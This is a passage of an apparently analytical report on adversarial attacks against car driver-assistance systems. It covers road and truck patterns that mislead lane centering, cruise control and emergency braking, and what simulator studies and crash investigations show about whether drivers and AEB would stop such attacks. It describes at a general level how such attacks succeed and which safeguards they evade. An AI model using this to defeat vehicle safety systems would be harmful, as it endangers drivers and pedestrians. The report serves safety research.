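The Camry and the Lexus were driven at about 28 mph, and the cars in the traffic-sign study at 5 mph. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 53 m to stop from 65 mph, more than five times the distance it needs from 28 mph. If AEB cannot identify a roadside obstacle in time at 28 mph, it is even less likely to prevent a collision with that obstacle at highway speed.

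None of these tests measured how a surprised driver reacts. In the Camry and Lexus tests, the people in the car knew about the attack and let the collision happen. Sato and colleagues surveyed other drivers about the road pattern, but only online and with still images. The tests therefore measure what the car does by itself. A driver might have prevented some of the collisions, especially the slower ones behind another vehicle.

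Repeated trials are expensive because each one needs a clear road and may damage the car. Of the 30 traffic-sign combinations, 28 failed in all three runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63% for any one of them. Showing that a safeguard works takes even more runs. To show with 95% confidence that AEB prevents at least 90% of collisions would take 29 runs in a row without a collision. For 99%, it would take 299, all with the same car, obstacle and speed.

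## Experiments on whether drivers notice and take over

None of the tests on real cars involved a surprised driver. Such a driver would have two chances to prevent the crash. One is to see the pattern and take over before it affects the car. The other is to notice that the car is behaving wrongly, and then to brake or steer in time. If *p* is the share of drivers who take over because of the pattern, *q* the share of the others who notice the wrong behaviour, and *r* the share of those who then act in time, then

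share of crashes that drivers prevent = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *r*.

If 10% of drivers take over when they see the pattern, 80% of the others notice the car's wrong behaviour, and half of those who notice act in time, drivers prevent 46% of the crashes. An attack can therefore fail even if few drivers find the pattern suspicious.

Two surveys give an idea of *p*. The evidence on *q* and *r* comes mostly from driving-simulator studies of silent failures, in which the automation makes a mistake without giving an alarm. A successful attack on the network also causes a silent failure, because the software treats the network's false estimate as correct.

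### Whether drivers see the pattern as a danger

For their follow-up paper on the road pattern, Sato and colleagues recruited 100 drivers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants were asked to imagine driving with lane centering switched on. They saw still images of a local road, showing the view from the driver's seat 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the car would reach the lane line. In the last image, the pattern was 7 m ahead and about to take effect. For each image, participants said whether they would take over. They saw the pattern at three levels of visibility and, for comparison, a road patch without it. The researchers described the survey as being about road surfaces and did not mention attacks.

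At 2.5 seconds or earlier, fewer than 20% would have taken over for the most visible pattern. Fewer than 15% would have done so for the two subtler patterns, about the same as for the clean patch. Even in the last image, with dense white marks directly ahead, fewer than 25% would have taken over.

The comparison with the clean patch is more informative than the percentages alone, because someone who would take over for any patch on the road has not recognised an attack. The subtler patterns themselves seem to have prompted hardly anyone to act. With 100 participants, a rate of 15% has a sampling error of about ±7 percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

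The rates were probably low because people saw the pattern, which was in a picture in front of them, but thought it harmless. That is a sensible judgment on a road with ordinary dirt and repairs. Asking drivers to watch the road more carefully would not change that judgment unless they also knew that such marks can mislead the car.

The survey's design could have raised or lowered the rates. To filter out random answers, the researchers accepted only people who said they would not take over on the unaltered road. This probably also excluded some of the most cautious drivers, which lowers the rates. But every image came with a question about taking over, which may have raised the rates because drivers get no such prompt on a real journey. The still images also left out the car's motion, and the survey ended before the car would have begun to swerve, so it doesn't measure *q* or *r*.

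Zhou and colleagues tested whether people notice altered image data on OpenPilot's screen. Thirty people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and watched highway videos. The patterns in the videos came from the random method, the standard gradient method and the optimised attack at three levels of visibility. After each video, participants said whether they had noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control. They then answered the same question about an enlarged still image.

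More than 75% of viewers would have taken over because of the random pattern. For the two fainter versions of the optimised attack, none of the 30 viewers would have taken over after the video, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Fewer than 20% would have done so after the enlarged image. The viewers had nothing to do except look for something wrong on the screen, so drivers on a real road would probably notice less.

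The paper reports that 99% of its 30 participants would look at the screen while driving, although no whole number out of 30 gives that percentage. A third would look at it for most of the drive. Drivers who watch the screen might be more likely to spot a crude pattern, but they would be less able to see the real gap closing.

The participants also saw a picture of the pattern that Guo and colleagues had designed for the back of a truck, and 80% said they would take over. A strange pattern on a vehicle probably stands out more than a dirty patch on a road. But the participants had just judged a series of altered images, and the researchers did not show them a truck with ordinary artwork for comparison. On the road, some drivers might mistake the pattern for an advertisement. Zhou and colleagues conclude that physical patterns cannot escape human detection, but one picture is weak evidence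 for such a broad claim.

### When the car leaves its lane without an alarm

If the pattern does not alarm the driver, the car's movement has to. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested this with 32 drivers in a simulator that used the body of a VW Golf on a moving platform. A Level 2 system drove them along a country road for 8.7 km without a fault. The car then entered a bend with a radius of 190 m. The system could use a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s², which is enough for this bend only up to

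√(3 × 190) = 23.9 m/s, or 86 km/h.

The car was going too fast and drifted into the oncoming lane. When it crossed the centre line, it was 2.75 seconds from a collision with an approaching vehicle. A warning followed 0.35 seconds later. The researchers had seen real cars with VW Travel Assist and Tesla Autopilot leave their lane in this way.

One driver, who had little confidence in such systems, steered through the bend manually. None of the other 31 kept the car in its lane. All 31 said that when the car was close to the centre line or about to cross it, they had realised they must intervene, so the warning gave them no new information. They were young, undistracted and aware of oncoming traffic, so an average driver would probably have done no better.

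Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds from the moment the car reached the line. That left at least a second before the collision, whereas a driver who took 2.5 seconds would have had a quarter of a second. Once these drivers recognised the problem, they reacted faster than the attack studies assume, but they recognised it too late to stay in the lane.

For comparison, Paula and colleagues put urgent steering reactions in manual driving at 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. They attribute part of the delay in their own test to drivers putting their hands back on the wheel, which took about 0.3 seconds in an earlier experiment. In another experiment they cite, a gust of wind pushed the car out of its lane. Drivers who were steering reacted in 0.69 seconds on average, and those using Level 2 assistance in 1.27 seconds.

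The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a study in which the automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane. An attack on lane centering may be harder to correct, because the system keeps steering the wrong way instead of switching off.

Drivers also have to choose the right action. In a second test by Paula and colleagues, the automatic emergency braking stopped the car for a vehicle that had already moved into a turning lane. A truck was following the car, and the driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Of the 32 drivers, 25 failed to do so, although half the group had read instructions based on real car manuals. UN Regulation 152 gives drivers the right to override emergency braking, but this result suggests many would not manage it in an emergency.

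### Slow failures and late braking

A slow failure gives the driver more time but is harder to notice. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how these two effects balance out. In their simulator, a car drove itself around a bend and at some point began to steer slightly too much or too little. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. On average, the time left before the car would have left the road was

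time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × *F* seconds,

where *F* is the time from the start of the failure to the edge of the road if nobody intervenes. The driver's reaction time is the rest of *F*, or 0.64 × *F* − 0.33 seconds. If the car would leave the road after 2.5 seconds, the average driver takes over after 1.3 seconds, with 1.2 seconds left. If it would take 5 seconds, the driver waits 2.9 seconds but still has 2.1 seconds left.

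Drivers therefore react more slowly to a slow failure, but with more time to spare. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may add up the error they see over time, so that a small error over a long period has the same effect as a large error over a short one. A fixed reaction time cannot reproduce this behaviour. But the formula does not work for very fast failures. For the 0.89 seconds of the road-pattern attack, it gives a reaction time of 0.24 seconds, much shorter than the steering reaction times that Paula and colleagues report.

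In some trials, drivers also had to listen for certain letters and count them. This reduced the time left at takeover by only about 0.1 seconds and made the steering corrections about 12% smaller. Variation between the same driver's trials had a much larger effect, accounting for 61% of the spread in the predicted time left, compared with 35% for differences between drivers.

The drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but every trial contained a fault and they had little to do except wait for it. When Mole and colleagues used the variation they had measured to simulate plausible failures on the road, their model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

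Drivers may react late when an attack on cruise control makes the car approach the vehicle ahead. In earlier work that Mole and colleagues describe, drivers took longer to brake when cruise control failed silently than when they were driving manually, and longer still when the situation was less critical. One explanation is that drivers expect the vehicle ahead to look larger before cruise control brakes, so they disregard the first signs of a real problem.

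Paula and colleagues cite an experiment in which the Level 2 system did not respond to a braking vehicle ahead. Drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving. Adding this delay to the mean of 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object gives 2.1 to 2.6 seconds. The usual assumption of 2.5 seconds may therefore be about right for a supervising driver in this situation. Another study they cite found that people who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could brake about as quickly as in manual driving.

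### Missed hazards and the effect of preparation

Some drivers do not take over in time. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulated city where the automation failed to detect six hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or a parked car pulling out. The drivers had already experienced one practice failure. In 32 of 218 events (15%), they did not take over before the collision. Six hazards for each of 48 drivers should have produced 288 events, so 70 are missing. The share without a takeover would be 11% if drivers had taken over in all of the missing events, and 35% if they had taken over in none.

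Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful as soon as the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so the experiment did not test whether the action would have prevented the collision. On average, drivers took over 1.1 seconds before impact. A car braking hard from 50 km/h, at 8 m/s², stops in 12 m, a distance it would cover in 0.87 seconds without braking. A driver who took over at the average time could just have stopped, but the times varied so much that many drivers probably could not.

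The odds of taking over were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times lower for hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. In an attack on cruise control, the vehicle ahead is in plain view, so drivers should do better than with the hidden hazards. The effect of darkness is more worrying, because the attack simulations did not test night driving.

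The experiments differ in how well they prepared drivers for a failure:

| Experiment | Failures per driver | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula and colleagues, bend | 1 | Half had read about the system's limits | None of 31 stayed in the lane |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 | One practice failure | Takeover in 85% of 218 events |
| Mole and colleagues | 48 or more | A fault in every trial | Car left the road in 0.25% of trials |

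Better-prepared drivers had better results, although the urgency of the failures and the definition of success also varied. Even the least prepared drivers had used the system for only a few minutes before it failed. A real attack might come after months of trouble-free driving, when drivers have even less reason to expect a problem.

### Trust, distraction and hands on the wheel

Paula and colleagues cite several studies that suggest how supervision changes over those months. In a long-term IIHS study, drivers took their hands off the wheel more often as they became familiar with the system. A survey of Tesla owners found that they trusted the system more as they used it and came to overestimate what it could do. In a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 90% of participants regularly used a Level 2 system without knowing the limits described in its manual.

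Showing drivers more information can also increase their trust in a system that is failing. Wang and colleagues gave three quarters of their participants a head-up display, which projects images onto the driver's view of the road. The displays marked the objects the system had detected, showed its planned path, or did both. Displays that included the planned path raised the average trust rating by 16 to 21 points compared with no display. The overall average was 46. Marking the detected objects alone improved drivers' awareness of the situation.

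The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. A display that marks detected objects would also help against only some attacks. A missing marker can reveal that the system has not detected a pedestrian, but if an attack changes only the estimated distance to a truck, the truck still has its marker and the driver sees nothing wrong.

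Distracted drivers do not necessarily switch the assistance off. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 drivers turn cruise control on and off as they liked in a simulator. The drivers used it less in complex traffic, but solving arithmetic problems had no significant effect on how much they used it. An attack on cruise control could therefore easily happen while the driver is distracted. The experiment did not include a failure, so it did not measure how much worse a distracted driver would respond.

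Looking at the road does not guarantee a good response either. When a driver steers, the eyes guide the hands, and automatic steering interrupts this link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an obstacle-avoidance experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than those steering manually. Yet they swerved further after taking over and came closer to a collision, having lost practice at controlling the car from moment to moment.

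Keeping the driver's hands involved may reduce this problem. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of sharing the steering between driver and automation, with 24 drivers in a simulator. In one, both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers had told participants that the system might make dangerous mistakes.

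When drivers shared the steering, they reacted sooner by more than one standard deviation. Part of this difference may come from the measurements, because George and colleagues defined the start of a reaction differently in the two modes. The smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist, which does not depend on that definition, was also longer with shared steering, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. Drivers tended to report more control in the trials where they reacted more slowly, so their own sense of control is a poor measure of safety. The group was small and from one university, and the researchers regard their findings as preliminary.

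### What driver monitoring can detect

According to *PADA-AD Test*, which describes a method for testing how drivers take over, Level 2 systems typically check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, whether the driver's eyes are on the road, or both, and warn the driver if not. Neither check shows whether the driver understands that the car is doing something wrong.

Checks that drivers' hands are on the wheel are also too slow to interrupt an attack. The system in the experiment by Paula and colleagues followed a UN regulation for steering assistance. It first reminded drivers to touch the wheel after 15 seconds without contact, then gave a louder warning after 30 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers 417 m in 15 seconds. In the earlier example of a car accelerating at 0.5 m/s², the collision comes after 9 seconds, before a driver who has just let go of the wheel would get any reminder.

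Monitoring drivers is therefore useful mainly if it keeps them engaged before anything goes wrong. In that experiment, none of the 31 drivers kept the car in its lane, even though the reminders were active throughout the drive. But there was no group without reminders, so the result does not show how much they helped. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could respond sooner than a sensor in the steering wheel. However, *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* concludes that keeping attention on the road is not enough for a timely and adequate response, though it also reports that an early prompt to start monitoring the scene improved drivers' awareness. During an attack, the system has no basis for giving such a prompt unless it detects that its own estimate is wrong.

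### How real drivers compare with the simulated one

None of these simulator experiments surprised drivers with an adversarial attack on the car's perception. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that can stage such attacks in a simulator or on a real car while recording brain activity, eye movements and every takeover, but it reports no results from drivers. For now, any comparison with the simulated driver has to rely on experiments with ordinary silent failures.

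The simulated driver in the cruise control study notices any anomaly on its list within a hundredth of a second and responds 2.5 seconds later. How much this assumption affects the prevention rate depends on the attack.

The simulation makes drivers look too reliable when the attack produces an obvious sign of danger. With AEB off, the simulated driver and the command limits prevented all 534 crashes from the standard gradient method. If 15% of drivers failed to respond, as in the city experiment, about 80 of those crashes could still happen. The same caution applies to the replayed-video test, in which the simulated driver prevented every crash.

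For attacks on the steering, the simulated driver used by Chen and colleagues starts to react too early but then takes too long to steer, and these two errors partly cancel out. It begins to react when the car is within 0.5 m of the lane line, while the drivers in the bend experiment waited until the car was almost at the line. In the earlier example, a car at 50 mph has 0.9 m to spare and reaches the line after 1.9 seconds. The simulated driver notices the drift after about 1.3 seconds and steers after 3.8. A driver who needs 1.18 to 1.74 seconds from the moment the car reaches the line steers after 3.1 to 3.6 seconds.

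An attentive real driver would therefore act slightly sooner than the simulated one, but still after the car had left its lane. So the simulated driver probably succeeded in nearly half of the curvature attacks because the steering error was mild or because OpenPilot drifted on its own. A driver who is looking away would respond more slowly than the simulated one.

In the slow attack on cruise control, the simulated driver probably does worse than real ones. Its short noticing time makes little difference because the following-distance rule applies so late. The simulated driver and the command limits together prevented only 17.4% of crashes. If attentive drivers prevented 90% of crashes and inattentive drivers none, real drivers would prevent 18% even if only one in five were paying attention. The 90% is an assumption, and drivers who expect the cruise control to brake may wait too long.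 But the experiments on slow steering failures suggest that people watching the road do not usually wait until the last moment.

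## What crash records show about emergency braking and supervising drivers

Unlike the simulator experiments, in which researchers staged every failure, crash records cover failures that occurred in ordinary traffic, across millions of cars. These failures can require the same response from the driver or AEB as an attack would. If a network fails to detect a parked fire engine, the planner treats the road as empty, and only the driver or AEB can still prevent the crash.

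AEB handles many ordinary failures well, such as a fast approach to a car in plain view. An attacker, however, can avoid those and cause a slow drift or a sideways swerve instead. Figures from ordinary traffic therefore probably overstate how well the same safeguards would work against an attack.

### Whether anyone has attacked a car in traffic

No one appears to have publicly attributed a crash on a public road to an adversarial pattern. The Camry and Lexus collisions happened in researchers' tests.

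The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none has occurred. Police officers record the point of impact, the weather and the injuries, but not what a neural network detected. A truck with an adversarial pattern on its back can drive away, and an attack that alters image data inside the car leaves nothing on the road. An investigator who has the car's logs may see only a wrong distance estimate, which also happens without an attack. Frequent and obvious attacks would probably have been discovered by now, but a rare one could be mistaken for an ordinary failure.

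### How many rear-end crashes AEB prevents

The largest estimate comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million cars and light trucks from model years 2015 to 2023. Nine manufacturers listed the equipment on each vehicle, and analysts matched the vehicles to police reports from 16 states. They found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash, including 2.1 million in crashes of a type that one of the systems is meant to prevent.

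Nobody knows how far each of these vehicles drove, so the analysts could not calculate crashes per mile. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which compares two kinds of crash. AEB should reduce the number of times a car hits the vehicle ahead, but should not affect how often another vehicle hits it from behind. The second number therefore serves as a measure of how much the cars are on the road:

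effectiveness = 1 − (*A*₁ / *B*₁) / (*A*₀ / *B*₀).

*A* is the number of cars that hit the vehicle ahead, and *B* is the number hit from behind; 1 means with AEB and 0 means without it. For example, suppose 1,000 cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead and 1,000 were hit from behind, while 510 cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead and 1,000 were hit from behind. The effectiveness would be 49%. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other conditions.

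By this measure, AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 49.7%. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 41.8% for crashes with a serious or fatal injury. PARTS suggests that the most severe crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle.

The narrow interval covers only sampling error. If AEB sometimes brakes so hard that the car behind cannot stop, cars with AEB would be hit from behind more often, and the method would exaggerate the benefit. If such crashes rose by 5%, the true reduction would be 46.6% instead of 49.1%. PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage to support its method.

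An IIHS study avoids this assumption by counting crashes per registered vehicle. According to F&I and Showroom's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*, it found that AEB reduced by 43% the rate at which pickup trucks rear-ended other vehicles. The data came from police reports in 25 states from 2017 to 2020. PARTS also found AEB less effective on full-size pickups than on other vehicles, so the two results are reasonably consistent.

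Newer systems work better, reducing rear-end crashes by 51.6% in model years 2021–2023, compared with 45.5% in model years 2015–2017. Few recent cars lack AEB, which leaves few for comparison, and newer cars tend to crash less for other reasons. PARTS therefore subtracted the estimated effect of a car's newness from the results for model years 2020 and later. An earlier analysis, summarised in PARTS's *Partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025), gives almost the same figures, but it is not an independent check because it used the same vehicles and crashes.

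### What the 49% measures

The cars without AEB also had drivers, and a rear-end crash enters the data only if the driver failed to prevent it. The 49% is therefore roughly the share of drivers' failures in which AEB prevents the crash. This figure already reflects situations that are hard for both the driver and AEB, so it is more useful than a test of AEB alone, which could show how often both fail only if we assumed that they fail independently.

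In the cruise control simulations by Zhou and colleagues, adding independent-sensor AEB to the driver and command limits reduced crashes from 826 to 487, preventing 41% of those the other safeguards had missed. That is close to the 49% in real traffic, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since the simulated crashes came from a slow drift and the real ones had many causes. Chen and colleagues found that independent-sensor AEB prevented every forward collision. Real systems failed to prevent about half of rear-end crashes even though nobody was trying to deceive them, so 100% is probably too optimistic for a production car.

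Three features of the data make the comparison inexact:

- Every car with AEB in the PARTS study also had forward collision warning. Some of the 49% is therefore due to drivers who braked after an alert.
- The manufacturers recorded what they had installed, and some drivers may have switched AEB off. With AEB on in every car, the reduction might have been larger.
- Police reports leave out many minor collisions. If AEB turns a 20 mph impact into a 3 mph bump that nobody reports, PARTS counts the crash as prevented, while the attack studies would count it as a crash.

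The data also do not show whether cruise control was on. Most of the drivers were probably controlling the speed themselves, so ordinary rear-end crashes seldom involve cruise control speeding the car up again after AEB has released the brakes.

### Pedestrians and cars that leave the road

The benefit is much smaller outside rear-end crashes. The table gives the reductions PARTS found for each system. Lane keeping assistance steers the car back when it drifts towards a line, whereas lane centering steers continuously.

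| System | Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Car hits the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| Pedestrian AEB | Car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Lane departure warning | Single car leaves the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warning and lane keeping | Single car leaves the road | 5.3% | 9.2% | No clear effect |
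| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | Single car leaves the road | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |

The confidence intervals in the last row are wide (0.9% to 21.2% for serious or fatal crashes), so the figures do not show that lane centering adds anything to lane keeping. Drivers also switch lane systems off more often than AEB, so the estimates reflect both how well the systems work and how often people use them.

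These numbers are discouraging for defense against attacks that steer the car. A warning alone had no measurable effect on how often cars left the road, even though nobody was deceiving the warning system. An attack on OpenPilot's lane centering can also deceive that system, so a warning would probably help even less.

Estimates of the reduction in pedestrian crashes differ. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports 27%, about three times the PARTS figure and well above the 13.2% upper limit of the PARTS confidence interval. This may be partly because PARTS included cyclists and left out crashes without a reported injury, whereas the IIHS figure covers pedestrian crashes of all severities. The two studies also used different vehicles and comparison groups.

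### Darkness, speed and reflective clothing

IIHS found that pedestrian AEB made a negligible difference to crash risk on dark roads (Carrier Management, 2025). Cameras need light and contrast, and headlights show pedestrians late. Tests suggest that night performance is improving. *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* (AASHTO Journal) reports that cars tested at night by AAA, the American motoring association, avoided none of the pedestrian collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. These track tests used a few new cars and a standard dummy, so the effect in traffic will lag behind.

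Road workers and cyclists wear reflective strips so that drivers can see them at night. IIHS tested whether the strips also help AEB by driving three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy that crossed the track in different clothing. Automotive Dive names the cars as the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. According to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, the crosswalk was unlit in some runs and lit to 10 or 20 lux in others; federal guidance recommends 20 lux. Two of the three models hit the dummy in most runs, and reflective strips made some systems worse at detecting it. AAA's results with high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

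The strips on the clothing are the closest thing in ordinary road use to an adversarial pattern. Nobody designed them to deceive a network, but they can hide a person from the braking system while making that person easier for the driver to see. The results also show that a separate AEB sensor is not necessarily reliable. If an accidental pattern can defeat factory AEB, a deliberate one might too, but an attacker would have to find a pattern that works on an unfamiliar system. The results varied between car models, so a pattern that defeats one may not affect another.

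High speed is difficult because AEB has to recognise the obstacle from further away. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *V* and brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking at least *V*/16 seconds before the impact, with *V* in metres per second:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest start of full braking before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 8 m | 0.7 s |
| 62 mph | 48 m | 1.7 s |
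| 90 mph | 101 m | 2.5 s |

At 90 mph, AEB has to predict a collision reliably from 101 m away. A stationary vehicle at that distance fills little of the camera image. Radar can measure the distance, but it also receives reflections from signs, bridges and parked cars, so designers make AEB and cruise control less likely to brake for stationary objects at high speed. PARTS also found AEB less effective in bad weather and on poor road surfaces, where a car needs more distance to stop and its sensors may detect less.

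### What the rules require of AEB

Most new American cars have AEB because manufacturers chose to install it. Twenty carmakers voluntarily committed to doing so in 2016, and by the end of 2023 each had put AEB on at least 95% of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story in French. The commitment did not guarantee how well the systems would work.

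Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, would set minimum requirements for automatic emergency braking. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

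A car passes the avoidance tests if it does not touch the target, which is a stationary, slower or braking vehicle ahead. For a stationary vehicle, AEB must work without help from the driver at speeds up to 50 mph. At higher test speeds, the test driver also brakes, but not hard enough to stop in time. Other tests check that AEB does not brake sharply for a steel plate in the road or when the car passes between two parked vehicles.

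The standard's current text dates from November 2024, when NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test. Most manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029, and small-volume manufacturers a year later. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, challenged the standard in court in January 2025, arguing that it was practically impossible to meet with available technology. The court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

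On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move both deadlines back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The agency still has to consider public comments, and the 2029 date applies until it issues a final rule, although its headline, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes the extension as settled. As a technical reason for the delay, NHTSA cited preliminary tests of 2025 models in which AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. In its notice, quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line, the agency wrote that some vehicles might otherwise be "prohibited from sale". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement reproduced in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

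UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, is less strict. AEB must work between 10 and 60 km/h and avoid a collision at closing speeds up to about 40 km/h (25 mph), but at 60 km/h the car may still hit the vehicle ahead at up to 35 km/h. A car can therefore meet this regulation with a system that would help little in an attack at highway speed.

Both sets of rules specify what the car must do in a test but let the manufacturer choose the sensors, so AEB that shares one camera with the cruise control can pass. Neither set includes a test with an adversarial pattern. The test targets look like ordinary vehicles and people, and an attacker would change that appearance.

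SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* notes that FMVSS 127 requires the car to tell the driver about a malfunction. This would help if a camera were dirty or disconnected. But during an adversarial attack, the network still receives clear images and produces plausible numbers, so a check for faulty hardware would find nothing wrong.

### What investigators found about supervising drivers

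There is no estimate for supervising drivers like the one for AEB, because nobody can compare cars that have a supervising driver with similar cars that have no driver. The evidence on drivers comes from official investigations of crashes involving Level 2 assistance.

The largest investigation concerned Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA first looked at collisions with stationary emergency vehicles and described 16 of them in June 2022. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Forward collision warning sounded in most of the crashes, though only just before impact, and AEB intervened in about half. In the 11 cases with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before the crash.

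When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency identified 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least 10. In most of the crashes it analysed, the driver braked or steered late or not at all.

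Five seconds is enough time for even a slow driver to stop. At 65 mph, someone who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard has to notice a stationary obstacle at least 4.3 seconds before they would hit it. The drivers in these crashes had enough time to react, so they were probably not watching or expected the car to brake. A model that assumes every driver reacts in 2.5 seconds would wrongly predict that most of these crashes were avoided.

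Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on driver attention. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because crashes continued in cars that had received it.

Two crashes investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closely resemble the attacks in the studies. In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane into the area between a highway and an exit ramp. With no vehicle ahead, the cruise control accelerated the car towards its set speed. About six seconds after the steering error began, the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The collision warning did not sound, and AEB did not brake, because neither was designed to detect that kind of barrier. The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

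A mixed attack on steering and speed would look much like the crash in which the network misread the lane, every command was within the permitted range, and the driver got no alarm. That error took several seconds to cause the crash, so an attentive driver could probably have corrected it.

In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot was following a vehicle that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated into the gap and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. The warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, and AEB did not activate. At that speed, a car travels less than 7 m in 0.49 seconds and needs 12 m to stop. In the Camry test, the warning came an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and AEB did not brake either. Because the fire engine was a large metal object directly ahead, the Camry's failure to brake cannot confidently be attributed to cardboard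 alone.

NHTSA is also investigating a newer system, Ford's BlueCruise, after two fatal crashes into stationary vehicles at night in early 2024. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to monitor their eyes. The agency upgraded the inquiry in January 2025. It found that Ford had designed the system's cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car is traveling at 62 mph or more, to avoid false detections. At those speeds, the driver is the main safeguard against hitting a stopped car, but has little time to see one on a dark highway.

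In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a Level 2 system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another inquiry, opened in October 2025, covers reports that cars using the system ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. Like an attack, glare can degrade the camera's view without the software returning control to the driver in time. But a driver can usually see glare and may become more careful, while an attack pattern that looks like ordinary dirt gives the driver no reason to do so.

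### Why the investigations cannot give a prevention rate

Crash records don't show how well drivers catch a system's errors, because when a driver notices an error and brakes in time, there is no crash and usually no report. If a system makes 10,000 dangerous errors and drivers correct 98% of them, investigators see 200 crashes. They would see the same number if the system made only 250 errors and drivers corrected 20%.

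Crash investigations over-represent inattentive drivers, since attentive ones tend to avoid the crash. NHTSA also chose its 211 frontal crashes because an attentive driver would have had time to act, so it is unsurprising that most of the drivers in them acted late. The files are evidence that long inattention happens and kills people, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. The simulator experiments are more useful for that, because they include the drivers who succeeded.

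The same selection affects the data on AEB. AEB intervened in about half of the 16 collisions with emergency vehicles, but the list leaves out the crashes it prevented, so this does not mean that it fails half the time. The PARTS estimate accounts for prevented crashes by comparing cars with and without AEB.

### How far ordinary effectiveness carries over

For an attack on cruise control, the answer depends mostly on whether the attack also deceives AEB. If AEB prevents a share *E* of the crashes that the driver misses when its data are correct, and the attack makes it useless in a share *d* of cases, then

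share prevented under attack = *E* × (1 − *d*).

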